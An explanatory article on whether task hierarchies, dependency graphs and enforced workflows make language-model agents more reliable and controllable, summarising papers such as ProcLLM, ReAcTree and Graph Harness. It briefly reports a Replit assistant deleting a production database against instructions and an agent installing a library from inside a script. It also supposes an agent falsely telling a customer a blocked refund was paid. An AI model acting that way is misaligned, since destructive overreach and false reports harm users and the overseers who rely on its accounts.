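# Whether explicit task hierarchies and dependency graphs make language-model agents more controllable and reliable

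## What an external task structure is and what it replaces

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with several steps. The model reads a description of the task and chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment, and ordinary software performs them. In many agents, the model also decides the order of the steps as it goes. Developers can instead specify the order in an external task structure, which can be a list, a hierarchy of subtasks or a graph of prerequisites. An external task structure represents a task's steps and their relations in a form that people and programs can read and edit, and it is stored outside the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). Developers can show the structure to the model as advice or write software that enforces it.

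Explicit task structures are much older than language models. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, represented each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The program then searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. Later, hierarchical task network (HTN) planners used a library of methods to break large tasks into smaller ones.

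People who build external task structures for language-model agents hope the agents will succeed more reliably, follow instructions better and be easier to understand. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists reliability and interpretability among the benefits of adding graphs to agents, but whether these benefits appear has to be tested empirically.

### The agent loop

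Engineers call the program around the model a harness (many papers say scaffold). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run some operation. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

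The best-known form of this loop is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The history at step *t* is a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and the model picks the next action with a probability that depends on *c*ₜ. *ReAct* added "thoughts", text the model produces that changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context and so influences later choices. A thought can split a goal into parts or note which parts are done.

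For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The shop's procedure is to check the customer's identity, look up the order, apply an eligibility rule (the customer must ask within 30 days of delivery), get a manager's approval if the amount is above 500 dollars, and send the payment. A customer asks for a 620-dollar refund for a coffee machine.

In a plain agent loop, the shop writes this procedure into the prompt and the model chooses each step. One run might start with the order lookup. The harness appends the order record, which shows delivery 12 days ago, and the model calls the identity check next. It then requests the manager's approval, receives it, calls the payment tool and writes to the customer. That run is correct, but the harness did not enforce any of its steps. If the model had failed to follow the line about 500 dollars, it could have called the payment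 tool straight after the lookup, and the harness would have run the call.

Sypherd (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, uses the term "implicit planning" for when a model repeatedly chooses its next step without producing a plan. Explicit planning means writing out a plan of several steps and then executing it. The distinction is a little blurred, because a ReAct thought may contain a plan. But that thought is one passage in a long transcript, and the harness treats it the same as the rest.

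In an agent loop, the order of the steps, their prerequisites and the progress so far are recorded only in a growing text history. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a position paper that counts 42 of 70 open-source agent projects as using the loop, identifies three consequences. First, if testing depends on a code change, no mechanism prevents the model from doing them in the wrong order. Second, when a step fails, the model chooses whether to retry, skip or replan, with no fixed limit on attempts. Third, a model that changes its mind can overwrite its plan, so nobody can later reconstruct which plan governed which action. Developers can reduce the second problem by capping the number of turns and the spending, as the loop described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* allows. These caps limit how much a failing run can spend, but they don't enforce the order of the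 steps.

The history is also limited in size, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation nears the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with something shorter. Anthropic's documentation warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. In Codex, according to Bolin, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. People cannot read that item, so after compaction they may be unable to inspect part of the record of progress.

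### What a structure can represent

The simplest external structure is an ordered list. The shop could write down its five steps in sequence and tick them off. A hierarchy adds levels, with each task standing above the smaller tasks that make it up:

- Handle the refund request
  - Decide whether a refund is due
    - Check the customer's identity
    - Look up the order
    - Apply the eligibility rule
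  - Pay the refund
    - Get approval, if the amount is above 500 dollars
    - Send the payment

The extra level is useful when a person wants to discuss or replace a whole part of the work, such as how the shop decides whether a refund is due, without changing the payment steps. It does not by itself specify which steps depend on which others.

A dependency graph does settle that. It consists of steps joined by arrows that show which must finish before which. For the refund, the arrows amount to this:

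| Step | What must finish first |
|---|---|
| Check the customer's identity | Nothing |
| Look up the order | Nothing |
| Apply the eligibility rule | Order lookup |
| Get approval (above 500 dollars only) | Eligibility rule |
| Send the payment | Identity check, eligibility rule and any approval |

The graph restricts the order of steps less than the list does. For the 620-dollar refund, it allows four sequences, since the identity check can come at any point before payment, and it lets the identity check and the order lookup run at the same time. The arrows never lead back to where they started, so this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, which guarantees that at least one valid order exists. *Orla* (2026), a software library for running agents, uses the same rule and lets a stage start once every stage upstream of it is complete.

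Real procedures often involve more than prerequisites. The 500-dollar condition is a branch, because the next step depends on a result. If the shop lets customers retry the identity check after a mistake, the procedure contains a cycle and is no longer a DAG. A workflow with branches can represent both. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) argues that most planners for language models work best on sequences and near-DAGs. It also argues that loops, merging paths and reused steps form patterns that are only implicit in links between pairs of steps.

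All of these structures arrange steps. A step template specifies a single step's inputs, permitted tools, instructions and required output, along with a check on that output. The template for the eligibility step might supply the order record and today's date, permit only reading from the order database, and require "eligible" or "not eligible" together with the delivery date. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system from the bank BMO, similarly gives each node of a workflow graph its own portion of the bank's policy, a set of tools and a typed format for its result, so code can reject a result that doesn't match.

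### How strongly a structure binds

Any of these structures can be a suggestion or a constraint. People often confuse what a structure represents with how strictly it binds the agent. For example, a prompt can include a graph as advice, and program code can enforce a plain list.

An advisory plan is text that the model may depart from. Codex gives its model a tool named `update_plan` for writing and revising a task plan, but the loop that Bolin describes doesn't require the next tool call to follow the plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had a similar to-do list. *Todo Lists*, an older Anthropic documentation page, describes a move from a flat list to tasks that can carry "blocks" and "blocked by" links, which turn the list into a dependency graph that the model maintains. According to the current page, *Todo tracking*, these tools are available by default only on Claude Opus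 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models track multi-step work without a written list.

A model produces its output by sampling from probabilities, so a rule in a prompt holds only with some probability, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out. That probability may be high for a three-step recipe, but it falls as the number of rules grows. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a serious failure in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

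A stronger arrangement lets the model choose each action but has code check it before it takes effect. Claude Code supports this with hooks, functions that run at set points in the loop. The shop could install a hook that blocks any payment above 500 dollars unless the database holds a manager's approval. If the hook blocked a payment, the model would receive a rejection message and choose again. *UCAgent* (2026), an agent for verifying hardware designs, applies the check to each of the 31 stages in its workflow. The model can move to the next stage only when its output from the current one passes every test.

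*LLM-as-Code* argues that the only way to enforce a rule is to avoid asking the model to follow it. A hook can enforce a prohibition this way, because the code refuses the payment whatever the model produces. But it cannot make a required step happen. After a payment is blocked, the agent might ask for approval as the shop intended, give up, or wrongly tell the customer that the money is on its way.

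When a plan is fully enforced, code also handles routing, which means deciding which step comes next. In STAGE, a coordinating program gives the model one bounded task, checks the result, updates the shared record of the case and moves to a permitted next step. Luo and colleagues sum this up as "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction. It calls a system a "workflow" if predefined code directs the models and tools, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can predict.

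An enforced plan can come from the model itself. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions with the same model and the same possible actions. The first is a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model writes a plan, which is added to the prompt of the same loop as advice. In the third, the model declares one of four planning modes, and a fixed program hands the task to software built for that mode. A predefined plan runs as written, while a sequential plan allows changes to the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers, and a search plan runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising outcome. The model still does the planning in the third condition, but it cannot depart from the mode it declared. In STAGE, by contrast, a language model helps to draft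 the graph, and reviewers approve it before any case runs. The shop's manager would probably care about that review, because enforcing a bad plan only makes the agent do the wrong thing more consistently.

### Reliability, controllability and interpretability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures cause. They treat all four as separate from average success. Most experiments on task structures measure only success and how consistently it recurs. Pass^1 is the average success rate of a single run, and Pass^3 is the share of cases in which all three runs succeed.

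The pass^*k* measures come from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, and estimate the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The older measure pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. An agent that completes a refund correctly in four runs out of five scores 4/10, or 40%, on pass^3 and 100% on pass@3. Pass@3 may be enough for a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one, but not for a shop that pays out real money on the first attempt.

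Pass^1 and Pass^3 can differ widely. If one agent always handles 80% of the shop's cases correctly and always fails on the other 20%, its Pass^1 and Pass^3 are both 80%. If another agent has an independent 80% chance of success on every case, its Pass^1 is also 80%, but its Pass^3 is about 51% (0.8³). The shop can learn which cases not to give the first agent, but the second may fail on any case. Consistency alone is not enough either. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is a task's success rate, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score.

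They also measure whether repeated runs take similar paths. When code enforces a plan by fixing the order of steps, the paths become more alike almost by definition, so their similarity is weak evidence that the agent does its job better.

An agent is controllable if a person's instruction or edit changes its behaviour as intended, which can be tested. Suppose the shop lowers the approval threshold from 500 to 300 dollars and runs the same requests before and after. Refunds between those amounts should now wait for a manager, and all others should be handled as before. An edit can fail by having no effect or by changing other cases, and a test limited to the affected refunds would miss the second failure. Yao and colleagues already claimed this kind of control for ReAct because a person can edit the model's thoughts during a run. An external structure is a more stable place to make the change,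 but if the structure is only advisory, the model may ignore the edit along with the rest of the plan.

Wei uses the word more often for limits that apply regardless of what the model produces, such as a set order of recovery measures after a failure or a plan that stays fixed until someone issues a new version. Wei acknowledges that such limits reduce expressiveness, the range of procedures a structure can represent. For example, the proposed design rules out starting two alternative fixes at once and cancelling the slower one.

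Interpretability here means whether the structure explains what the agent did, not the research field that studies the computations inside a model. Sypherd notes that a written plan can help because it states the steps and the stopping criteria in readable form. But a plan that the agent did not follow explains nothing, and may mislead a reader who takes it for a record of events, so the plan must be compared with the log of actions. Oota and colleagues do this with a program that matches each declared step to actions in the log. The program accepts the run only if all the steps it can score appear in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between.

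Even a plan that passes this test explains the agent's behaviour only down to the level of its steps. If the agent refunds the coffee machine although the 30 days have run out, the graph and the log together can show that the eligibility step ran before payment and returned "eligible", which locates the mistake. The graph can't explain why the model misjudged the delivery date, because that happened inside the step and the graph shows only how the steps are connected.

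## Breaking a task into a hierarchy of subtasks

The shop's refund outline describes one fixed procedure. A hierarchical task network instead stores reusable methods, from which a program builds a hierarchy for the case at hand. A method consists of a name, the task it applies to, the preconditions for using it, and an ordered list of subtasks. For example, the shop could write two methods for the same task:

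| Name | Task | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay with approval | Pay the refund | Amount above 500 dollars | Get approval; send the payment |
| Pay directly | Pay the refund | Amount of 500 dollars or less | Send the payment |

The $620 refund meets only the first precondition, so the planner breaks "pay the refund" into getting approval and then making the payment. If no method breaks a task down, the task is primitive and the agent carries it out directly.

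### How ProcLLM works

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, built a system called ProcLLM that guides a language model with such a network. Its program keeps a list of tasks, which at first holds only "process user request", and repeats this cycle:

1. If a method matches the first task on the list, the program puts that method's subtasks in front of it. It continues until the first task is primitive.
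2. The program writes a prompt for that task alone, with the agent's notes and the result of its last action.
3. The model replies with one action. It can read a file, overwrite a file, add to a file or ask for a check.
4. If the model asks for a check, a separate model call receives the intended effect of the task and the few files that bear on it, and returns a pass or a fail with feedback.
5. After a pass, the program removes the task and expands the next one. After a fail, the task stays where it is and the feedback goes into the next prompt.

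The run ends when the list is empty or the agent has used its 100 rounds. In the travel problem, the top task expands into noting the trip details, choosing a departing flight, choosing a returning flight and choosing accommodation. The departing flight subtask passes its check once the notes contain a suitable flight number and its price.

ProcLLM enforces the order of the subtasks, so the model can't move on to the return flight until the departing flight has passed its check. Within a subtask, the model chooses its own actions, including when to request the check. ProcLLM's methods have no preconditions, and the program takes the first one that matches the task's name, so it could not choose between the shop's two payment methods based on the amount.

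### When splitting a task helps

Hsiao and colleagues state the condition for decomposition to help as an inequality:

P(whole task) < P(subtask 1) × P(subtask 2) × … × P(subtask *n*)

Splitting a task into subtasks makes an agent more likely to complete it only if the model does each subtask better in isolation or something catches its errors between subtasks. Without such checks, if the subtasks are independent and the model is exactly as good at each one alone as it is in the middle of the whole task, the chance of success stays the same.

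Hsiao and colleagues assume that a model chooses better actions when its prompt contains only what the current subtask needs. Some independent evidence supports this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple arithmetic steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes when the history contains their own earlier mistakes, which is another reason to start each subtask with a clean prompt. Models that reason before they answer largely avoid this second problem, so they gain less from the clean prompt.

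Catching errors can matter much more. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result:

| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 98% | 36% |
| Perfect checker, one retry | 99.96% | 98% |
| Checker that catches 70% of errors, one retry | 99.37% | 73% |

With a perfect checker, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. With the weaker checker, the success rate per step is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.98, because the model gets a second attempt only when the checker detects the error. Both calculations assume the checker never rejects correct work. ProcLLM's checker is a language model, so the third row is more realistic.

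Small changes in accuracy per step have large effects on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues show that a model with constant step accuracy *p* completes tasks of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the length of task the model has a 50% chance of finishing, from 34 steps to 69.

Voting can replace the checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks into single moves, over a million in all. For each move, their system, MAKER, sampled answers until one led every other by a fixed margin *k*, and it finished the puzzle without an error. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). At 98% accuracy and a margin of three, the vote goes wrong about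 once in 118,000 steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that each step of a split task can fail. Splitting still helps because a vote on a single move takes little compute and is easy to count, whereas two long answers rarely match.

### What breaks the independence assumption

These calculations all assume that errors are independent. Hsiao and colleagues state the assumption explicitly: a subtask's success depends only on whether its preconditions are met, regardless of what happened earlier. They add in a footnote that the assumption's soundness depends on the checker and on how strict the preconditions are. ProcLLM's methods have no preconditions, so in its case the soundness depends on the checker alone.

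The assumption fails badly when errors concentrate on a few steps. A model that always gets 49 steps right and the fiftieth wrong also has an average accuracy of 98%, but it never finishes the task, however often it retries. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. They put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked OpenAI's o4-mini for one move per call. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, so voting favored the wrong answer. With voting, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side and 16% of those with 12.

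LEAD addresses this by isolating the steps a little less. When the sampled answers disagree, it has the model play out the next eight moves, which can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction, and then takes a vote across several of these overlapping sequences. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%.

Subtasks can also depend on each other in ways that checking each one separately would miss. A flight may pass its own check and still use up the money for the hotel. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in a travel-booking system. If an agent fails to book anything, a retry usually fixes it. If a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in, every booking succeeded but the system needs a new plan. Daneshi and colleagues give each agent information about later steps so that it can choose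 compatible options, which is in tension with the idea of showing the model as little as possible.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also underestimate a task's success rate when errors are dependent. If 2% of refund requests contain a corrupted order record that makes every step fail, and every step succeeds for all other requests, each step succeeds 98% of the time and so does the whole task. Such differences between tasks affect how published success rates should be interpreted. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual success curves cannot determine whether it does, because a mixture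 of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk.

### What ProcLLM achieved

Hsiao and colleagues tested ProcLLM on four problem sets with a hand-written network and with no network, in which case the model received one task describing the finished result. On two of the sets they also tried a network written by a model. The travel set contained 43 requests for trips to a single city, simplified from a much harder benchmark. Each column below counts the requests in which the agent got everything right up to that point:

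| Model | Network | Departing flight | Returning flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | None | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | Hand-written | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| GPT-oss, 120 billion parameters | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss, 120 billion parameters | Hand-written | 81% | 60% | 40% |

The improvement is large, but errors still compound. With the network, GPT-oss chose the right departing flight for 35 requests. It then got the return flight right for 26 of those, and the hotel right for 17 of those 26. A shop or travel agency could not rely on an agent that completes 40% of a simplified booking task.

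The network also improved results on the other three sets. In the recipe set, the agent had to find a dish it could make from given ingredients, and over 20 problems the network raised GPT-oss's score from 0% to 25% and Nemotron's from 50% to 80%. In Blocks World, a classic planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss stayed at about 70% on the larger problems with the hand-written network and below 5% without it. The 20-billion-parameter version with the network did much better than the larger model without it, and often came close to the larger model with it. In the fourth set, the agent moves units around a map to surround a target, and on one of the harder settings the smaller model with the network again beat the larger one without it.

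Those comparisons depend on a weak baseline. Without a network, GPT-oss often alternated between reading the request and reading the problem description until it ran out of rounds. An earlier version of the paper, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), prints the agent's prompt, which helps to explain why. The agent sees the output of only its most recent action, so it loses anything it does not copy into its notes. An ordinary agent keeps earlier results in its history and would not have this problem in such short tasks. The comparisons therefore show that a network helps an agent with almost no memory, but they are much weaker evidence about agents like Codex or Claude Code.

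The prompt already told GPT-oss several times to take notes, but the model did so more reliably when note-taking was the current task and had its own check. Hsiao and colleagues could also reduce the looping in sets such as Blocks World by adding "have notes on the request and problem specification" to the final goal. They report no success rate for that version, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better-worded goal would have closed. They expect such fixes to become unwieldy when a problem has many goals.

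The networks also contained advice on how to solve the problems. In the Blocks World network, the first step is to unstack every block, which removes most of the difficulty because the model can then build the required stack from the table up. Part of the improvement comes from this strategy, and a fair test would also give it to the baseline in plain prose. The map set comes closer to such a test because, according to the earlier version of the paper, its problem description already includes advice to divide the units into groups. The network turned that advice into separate steps with checks, and success still rose.

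Hsiao and colleagues tested whether a person has to write the network by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write one from the problem description, the available actions and two example methods. On Blocks World and the map set, models did better with Gemini's networks than with none, and sometimes better and sometimes worse than with the hand-written ones. Gemini's plan for Blocks World resembled the human one, moving the misplaced blocks to the table and then building the goal. On the map set, it produced a general step called "plan strategy", where the human author had specified three groups and a separate move for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model than the ones that carried out the tasks, so its networks may have helped partly because they contained its knowledge of how to solve them. Generating good structures for messier work is harder.

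A task network added little running time, because each round took longer but the agent usually needed fewer rounds. However, while ProcLLM's program controlled which subtask came next, it did not limit the code that the model could write during a subtask. In one run, the model wrote a script that needed a missing Python library and tried to install the library from inside the script. Hsiao and colleagues warn that neither prompts nor task networks are a sufficient safeguard, and they recommend running the code in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage.

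### How finely to divide a task

It is not obvious when to stop dividing a task into smaller subtasks. "Pay the refund" may be too broad for a model that skips the approval step, while a separate subtask for opening each database record adds prompts and checks without preventing any likely error.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a planner, AdaPlan-H, to choose the level of detail for each task. It first writes a short plan for the whole task. If the task seems to need more detail, it expands the plan, up to three levels. A second model, the actor, receives all the levels in its prompt as advice.

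To create training examples, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write five three-level plans for each task from a record of a correct solution. They made three versions of each plan, with one, two and all three levels, and had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempt the task several times with each of the 15 candidates. They then trained the planner to produce the best-scoring plan with the fewest levels. A second round of training taught it to prefer better plans and better choices of depth.

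The planner was tested on ALFWorld, which consists of text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments. With Llama-3.1-8B as the actor, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 19% without a plan to 59% with the planner. A competing trained planner that writes only one level reached 52%, so most of the gain came from training the planner on what worked, and a smaller part from the adaptive depth.

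Plans from an untrained planner could hurt performance. When GPT-4o wrote the plans from a prompt with examples, the actors did worse than they did without a plan in eight of ten comparisons on ALFWorld. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 75% to 54% on unfamiliar tasks. On ScienceWorld, the same kind of plan helped in nine of ten comparisons.

Tan and colleagues also trained planners that always used the same number of levels. ALFWorld scores are success rates, and ScienceWorld scores are average rewards on a scale up to 100:

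| Levels | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 26 | 24 | 53 | 50 |
| Always two | 53 | 38 | 50 | 53 |
| Always three | 50 | 51 | 63 | 56 |
| Adaptive | 54 | 59 | 59 | 55 |

More detail in the plan usually helped. Adapting the level of detail to the task improved results on ALFWorld, but on ScienceWorld the planner that always wrote three levels did slightly better. Because plans could have at most three levels, the experiment does not show where extra detail starts to hurt on ScienceWorld. Tan and colleagues also tuned the depth to one small actor, and a more capable actor might need fewer levels. The upper levels were useful too, since scores fell in three of the four results columns when the actor saw only the most detailed level.

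### Control flow between subtasks

An ordered list of subtasks offers no alternative when one of them fails. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, addressed this with a tree that the agent grows as it works. Each agent node runs a ReAct loop on one subgoal with its own history. Besides thinking and acting, it can expand, which means it proposes new subgoals and chooses how to combine them:

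- A sequence node runs its subgoals in order and fails as soon as one fails.
- A fallback node tries its subgoals in order and succeeds as soon as one succeeds.
- A parallel node runs all its subgoals and takes the majority outcome.

For instance, when asked to put wine and juice on the coffee table, the agent created a subgoal for each drink and used fallback nodes to search one room after another. The plain ReAct agent kept searching the kitchen, but the wine was in a bedroom.

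Choi and colleagues compared the two designs on 100 household tasks in a simulated home with several rooms. Both had a store of examples from earlier successful runs and a working memory that recorded where the agent had seen each object. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in full by a small and a large version of two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5:

| Design | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 72B |
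|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 16 | 33 | 13 | 31 |
| Tree with sequence nodes only | 18 | 36 | 15 | 46 |
| Tree with sequence and fallback nodes | 28 | 58 | 38 | 61 |
| Tree with all three kinds | 30 | 58 | 37 | 61 |

With three of the four models, a tree that could only run subgoals in order was barely better than the plain loop. Most of the improvement came from fallback nodes, and parallel nodes added almost nothing. This fits how errors compound, since a sequence multiplies the success rates of its steps, while a fallback gives the agent another chance. Fallbacks also suit these tasks, which involve a lot of searching. The shop would have less use for them, because the agent should not look for another way to issue a refund that fails the eligibility rule.

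Each node saw only part of the history, and the working memory made up for this by letting nodes share what they had seen. Without that memory, Llama 3.1 70B completed 32% of tasks with the tree and 30% with the plain loop, so the hierarchy barely helped. The store of examples mattered most for small models. When Choi and colleagues removed both kinds of memory, Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with the tree than with the loop (2% against 7%), while the 72B model still did much better with the tree (31% against 13%). They attribute this to small models struggling to follow a complicated example. With the full tree, the 7B model beat the 72B model's plain loop, so a hierarchy can let a small model outperform a large one, but only if the small model can handle the format.

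The tree was also slower. On 19 tasks that both designs completed with Llama 3.1 70B, it took 199 seconds on average, compared with 109 for the loop.

Choi and colleagues examined all 39 tasks that the Qwen 72B tree failed. They traced 13 failures to poor searching, 12 to mistakes in carrying out a subgoal and 10 to ambiguous instructions. Only four came from missing or wrong subgoals, but the agent cannot revise subgoals once it has created them.

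## Graphs of goals, prerequisites and data dependencies

A dependency graph links steps directly, so a program can use it to work out which steps can start now and which ones a failure affects. How much it can work out depends on what the arrows represent.

### What an arrow can mean

An arrow from step A to step B can mean that A must finish before B starts, that B uses A's output, or that A is part of B. The refund procedure contains all three relations. The manager's approval must come before the payment, even if the payment tool uses no data from the approval. The eligibility rule uses the delivery date from the order lookup. Getting approval is part of paying the refund.

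The difference matters when a result changes. If the agent looks up the order again and gets a different delivery date, it must reapply the eligibility rule, because the rule used that date. But repeating the identity check has no effect on the lookup if the arrow between them only records that the shop prefers to check identity first.

*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labels each arrow with its type. A state arrow means that one step's effect satisfies a precondition of another, and a data arrow means that one step's output becomes another's input. An order arrow is only a preference, based on past experience or on two steps competing for a resource, and the program may remove it when repairing a plan. *GAP* (2025) uses only data arrows and lets two steps run in parallel if no arrow connects them. An arrow in *GRAFT* (2026) means only that an agent can legally call one tool after another.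 It does not mean that the later tool requires the earlier one.

As Wei notes, an unnecessary arrow delays a step but leaves the result correct, whereas a missing arrow lets a step start without something it needs. *HyperAgent* (2026) reduces this risk by tying arrows to the tools' declared inputs and outputs, so that software can check whether one tool produces what another requires.

### Ready steps and local repair

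Suppose the shop extends its procedure for the 620-dollar coffee machine to eight steps:

| Step | Must wait for |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the customer's identity | Nothing |
| 2. Look up the order | Nothing |
| 3. Apply the eligibility rule | 2 |
| 4. Calculate the amount | 2 |
| 5. Get the manager's approval | 3 and 4 |
| 6. Book a courier to collect the machine | 3 |
| 7. Send the payment | 1 and 5 |
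| 8. Write to the customer | 6 and 7 |

A step is ready if it has not yet run and every step it must wait for has finished. If all steps take equally long and the program starts every ready step at once, the ready set changes like this:

| Round | Ready set |
|---|---|
| 1 | Check identity; look up the order |
| 2 | Apply the eligibility rule; calculate the amount |
| 3 | Get approval; book the courier |
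| 4 | Send the payment |
| 5 | Write to the customer |

The eight steps take five rounds, the fewest possible, because the longest chain in the graph (steps 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) has five steps. The saving in real time may be small if the manager takes all afternoon to reply.

Suppose the manager rejects the request in round 3 because step 4 ignored a 50-dollar voucher. The agent must redo step 4 and any completed step that depends on it, which here is only the approval request. The identity check, order lookup, eligibility decision and courier booking do not need to be redone. A numbered list alone would show that steps 5 and 6 came after the mistake, but not whether they depended on it. Redoing everything from step 4 onwards would book a second courier.

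If the order lookup had returned the wrong order, every step except the identity check would be affected. The graph would show that the courier booking was wrong, but it contains no step for cancelling the booking. For this reason, Wei proposes labelling steps by their side effects, so that the program can freely retry a database query but takes more precautions with a payment.

Local repair also requires the graph to contain every dependency. If the courier's insurance were based on the refund amount but the graph had no arrow from step 4 to step 6, the repair would leave the insurance based on the old amount. An ordinary log would not reveal the problem because, as *GRADE* (2026) points out, it records the order in which steps ran but not what each step relied on.

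### The agent loop as a scheduler

Wei uses ready sets to compare agent loops with graphs. In this analysis, an agent loop is a scheduler whose ready set never contains more than one step, which the model chooses. A written plan in the prompt may improve the choice, but the loop still has only one step to run at a time. Some models can request several tool calls at once, which Wei treats as an intermediate case because the model still decides whether to do so.

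Wei's proposed alternative, Graph Harness, uses a fixed directed acyclic graph to work out which steps are ready to run. A step that depends on several earlier steps can require all of them to succeed or any one of them. In Wei's example, an agent searches and reads two files, finds a bug, tries two patches, runs the tests, updates the documentation and writes a report. An agent loop takes 11 turns to do this, and Graph Harness takes six rounds. These counts come from tracing the example by hand, assuming that the planner finds all the dependencies and opportunities for parallel work.

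In the example, Wei bans cancelling the slower of two fixes because doing so may leave half-finished changes behind. But under the rule for "any one of them", the program marks an alternative as skipped once another succeeds, even if the skipped one is still running. An implementer would have to decide what happens to the files the skipped fix has changed.

Wei sketches proofs of two guarantees. One is that a run always ends. If each step *v* has a time limit *τ*ᵥ and at most *b*ᵥ retries, the running time is at most the sum of *τ*ᵥ(*b*ᵥ + 1) over all steps, plus any time spent waiting for people. With a one-minute limit and two retries per step, the eight refund steps could run for at most 24 minutes, plus the wait for the manager. The bound covers one version of the plan, and a run that ends may still have failed.

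The other guarantee concerns correctness. Let *p*ᵥ be the probability that a result is correct given that it passed its check. If the checks' errors are independent, all results are correct with probability at least the product of the *p*ᵥ. For eight steps at 95% each, this lower bound is only about 66%. The graph ensures that each step gets checked, but it can't make the checks more reliable.

Wei has not implemented Graph Harness or measured its performance. Wei predicts that larger ready sets will improve results, especially on complex tasks, and describes a seven-group experiment that would separate this effect from the benefits of planning and recovery. Based on a manual review of 70 projects, Wei roughly estimates that 30–40% of agent tasks contain some natural parallelism. If a task is a simple chain, the ready set never exceeds one step, and the remaining advantages are limits on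 retries and a clear record of the plan.

### Atomic Task Graph

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Task Graph*, implemented and tested a related design, in which every node is eventually a single tool call and every arrow carries an output to an input. The system works in four stages:

1. It starts with a coarse graph and repeatedly replaces each broad node with a smaller graph. The replacement must take the same inputs and produce a compatible output, so the rest of the plan does not have to change.
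2. Before acting, the model simulates the plan to look for missing steps, unsuitable tools and wrong dependencies.
3. The program runs nodes whose inputs are available, in parallel where possible, and records each result.
4. If something fails, the program traces the failed nodes back to the broad node they all came from. It repairs the part of the graph around the failure and keeps the rest.

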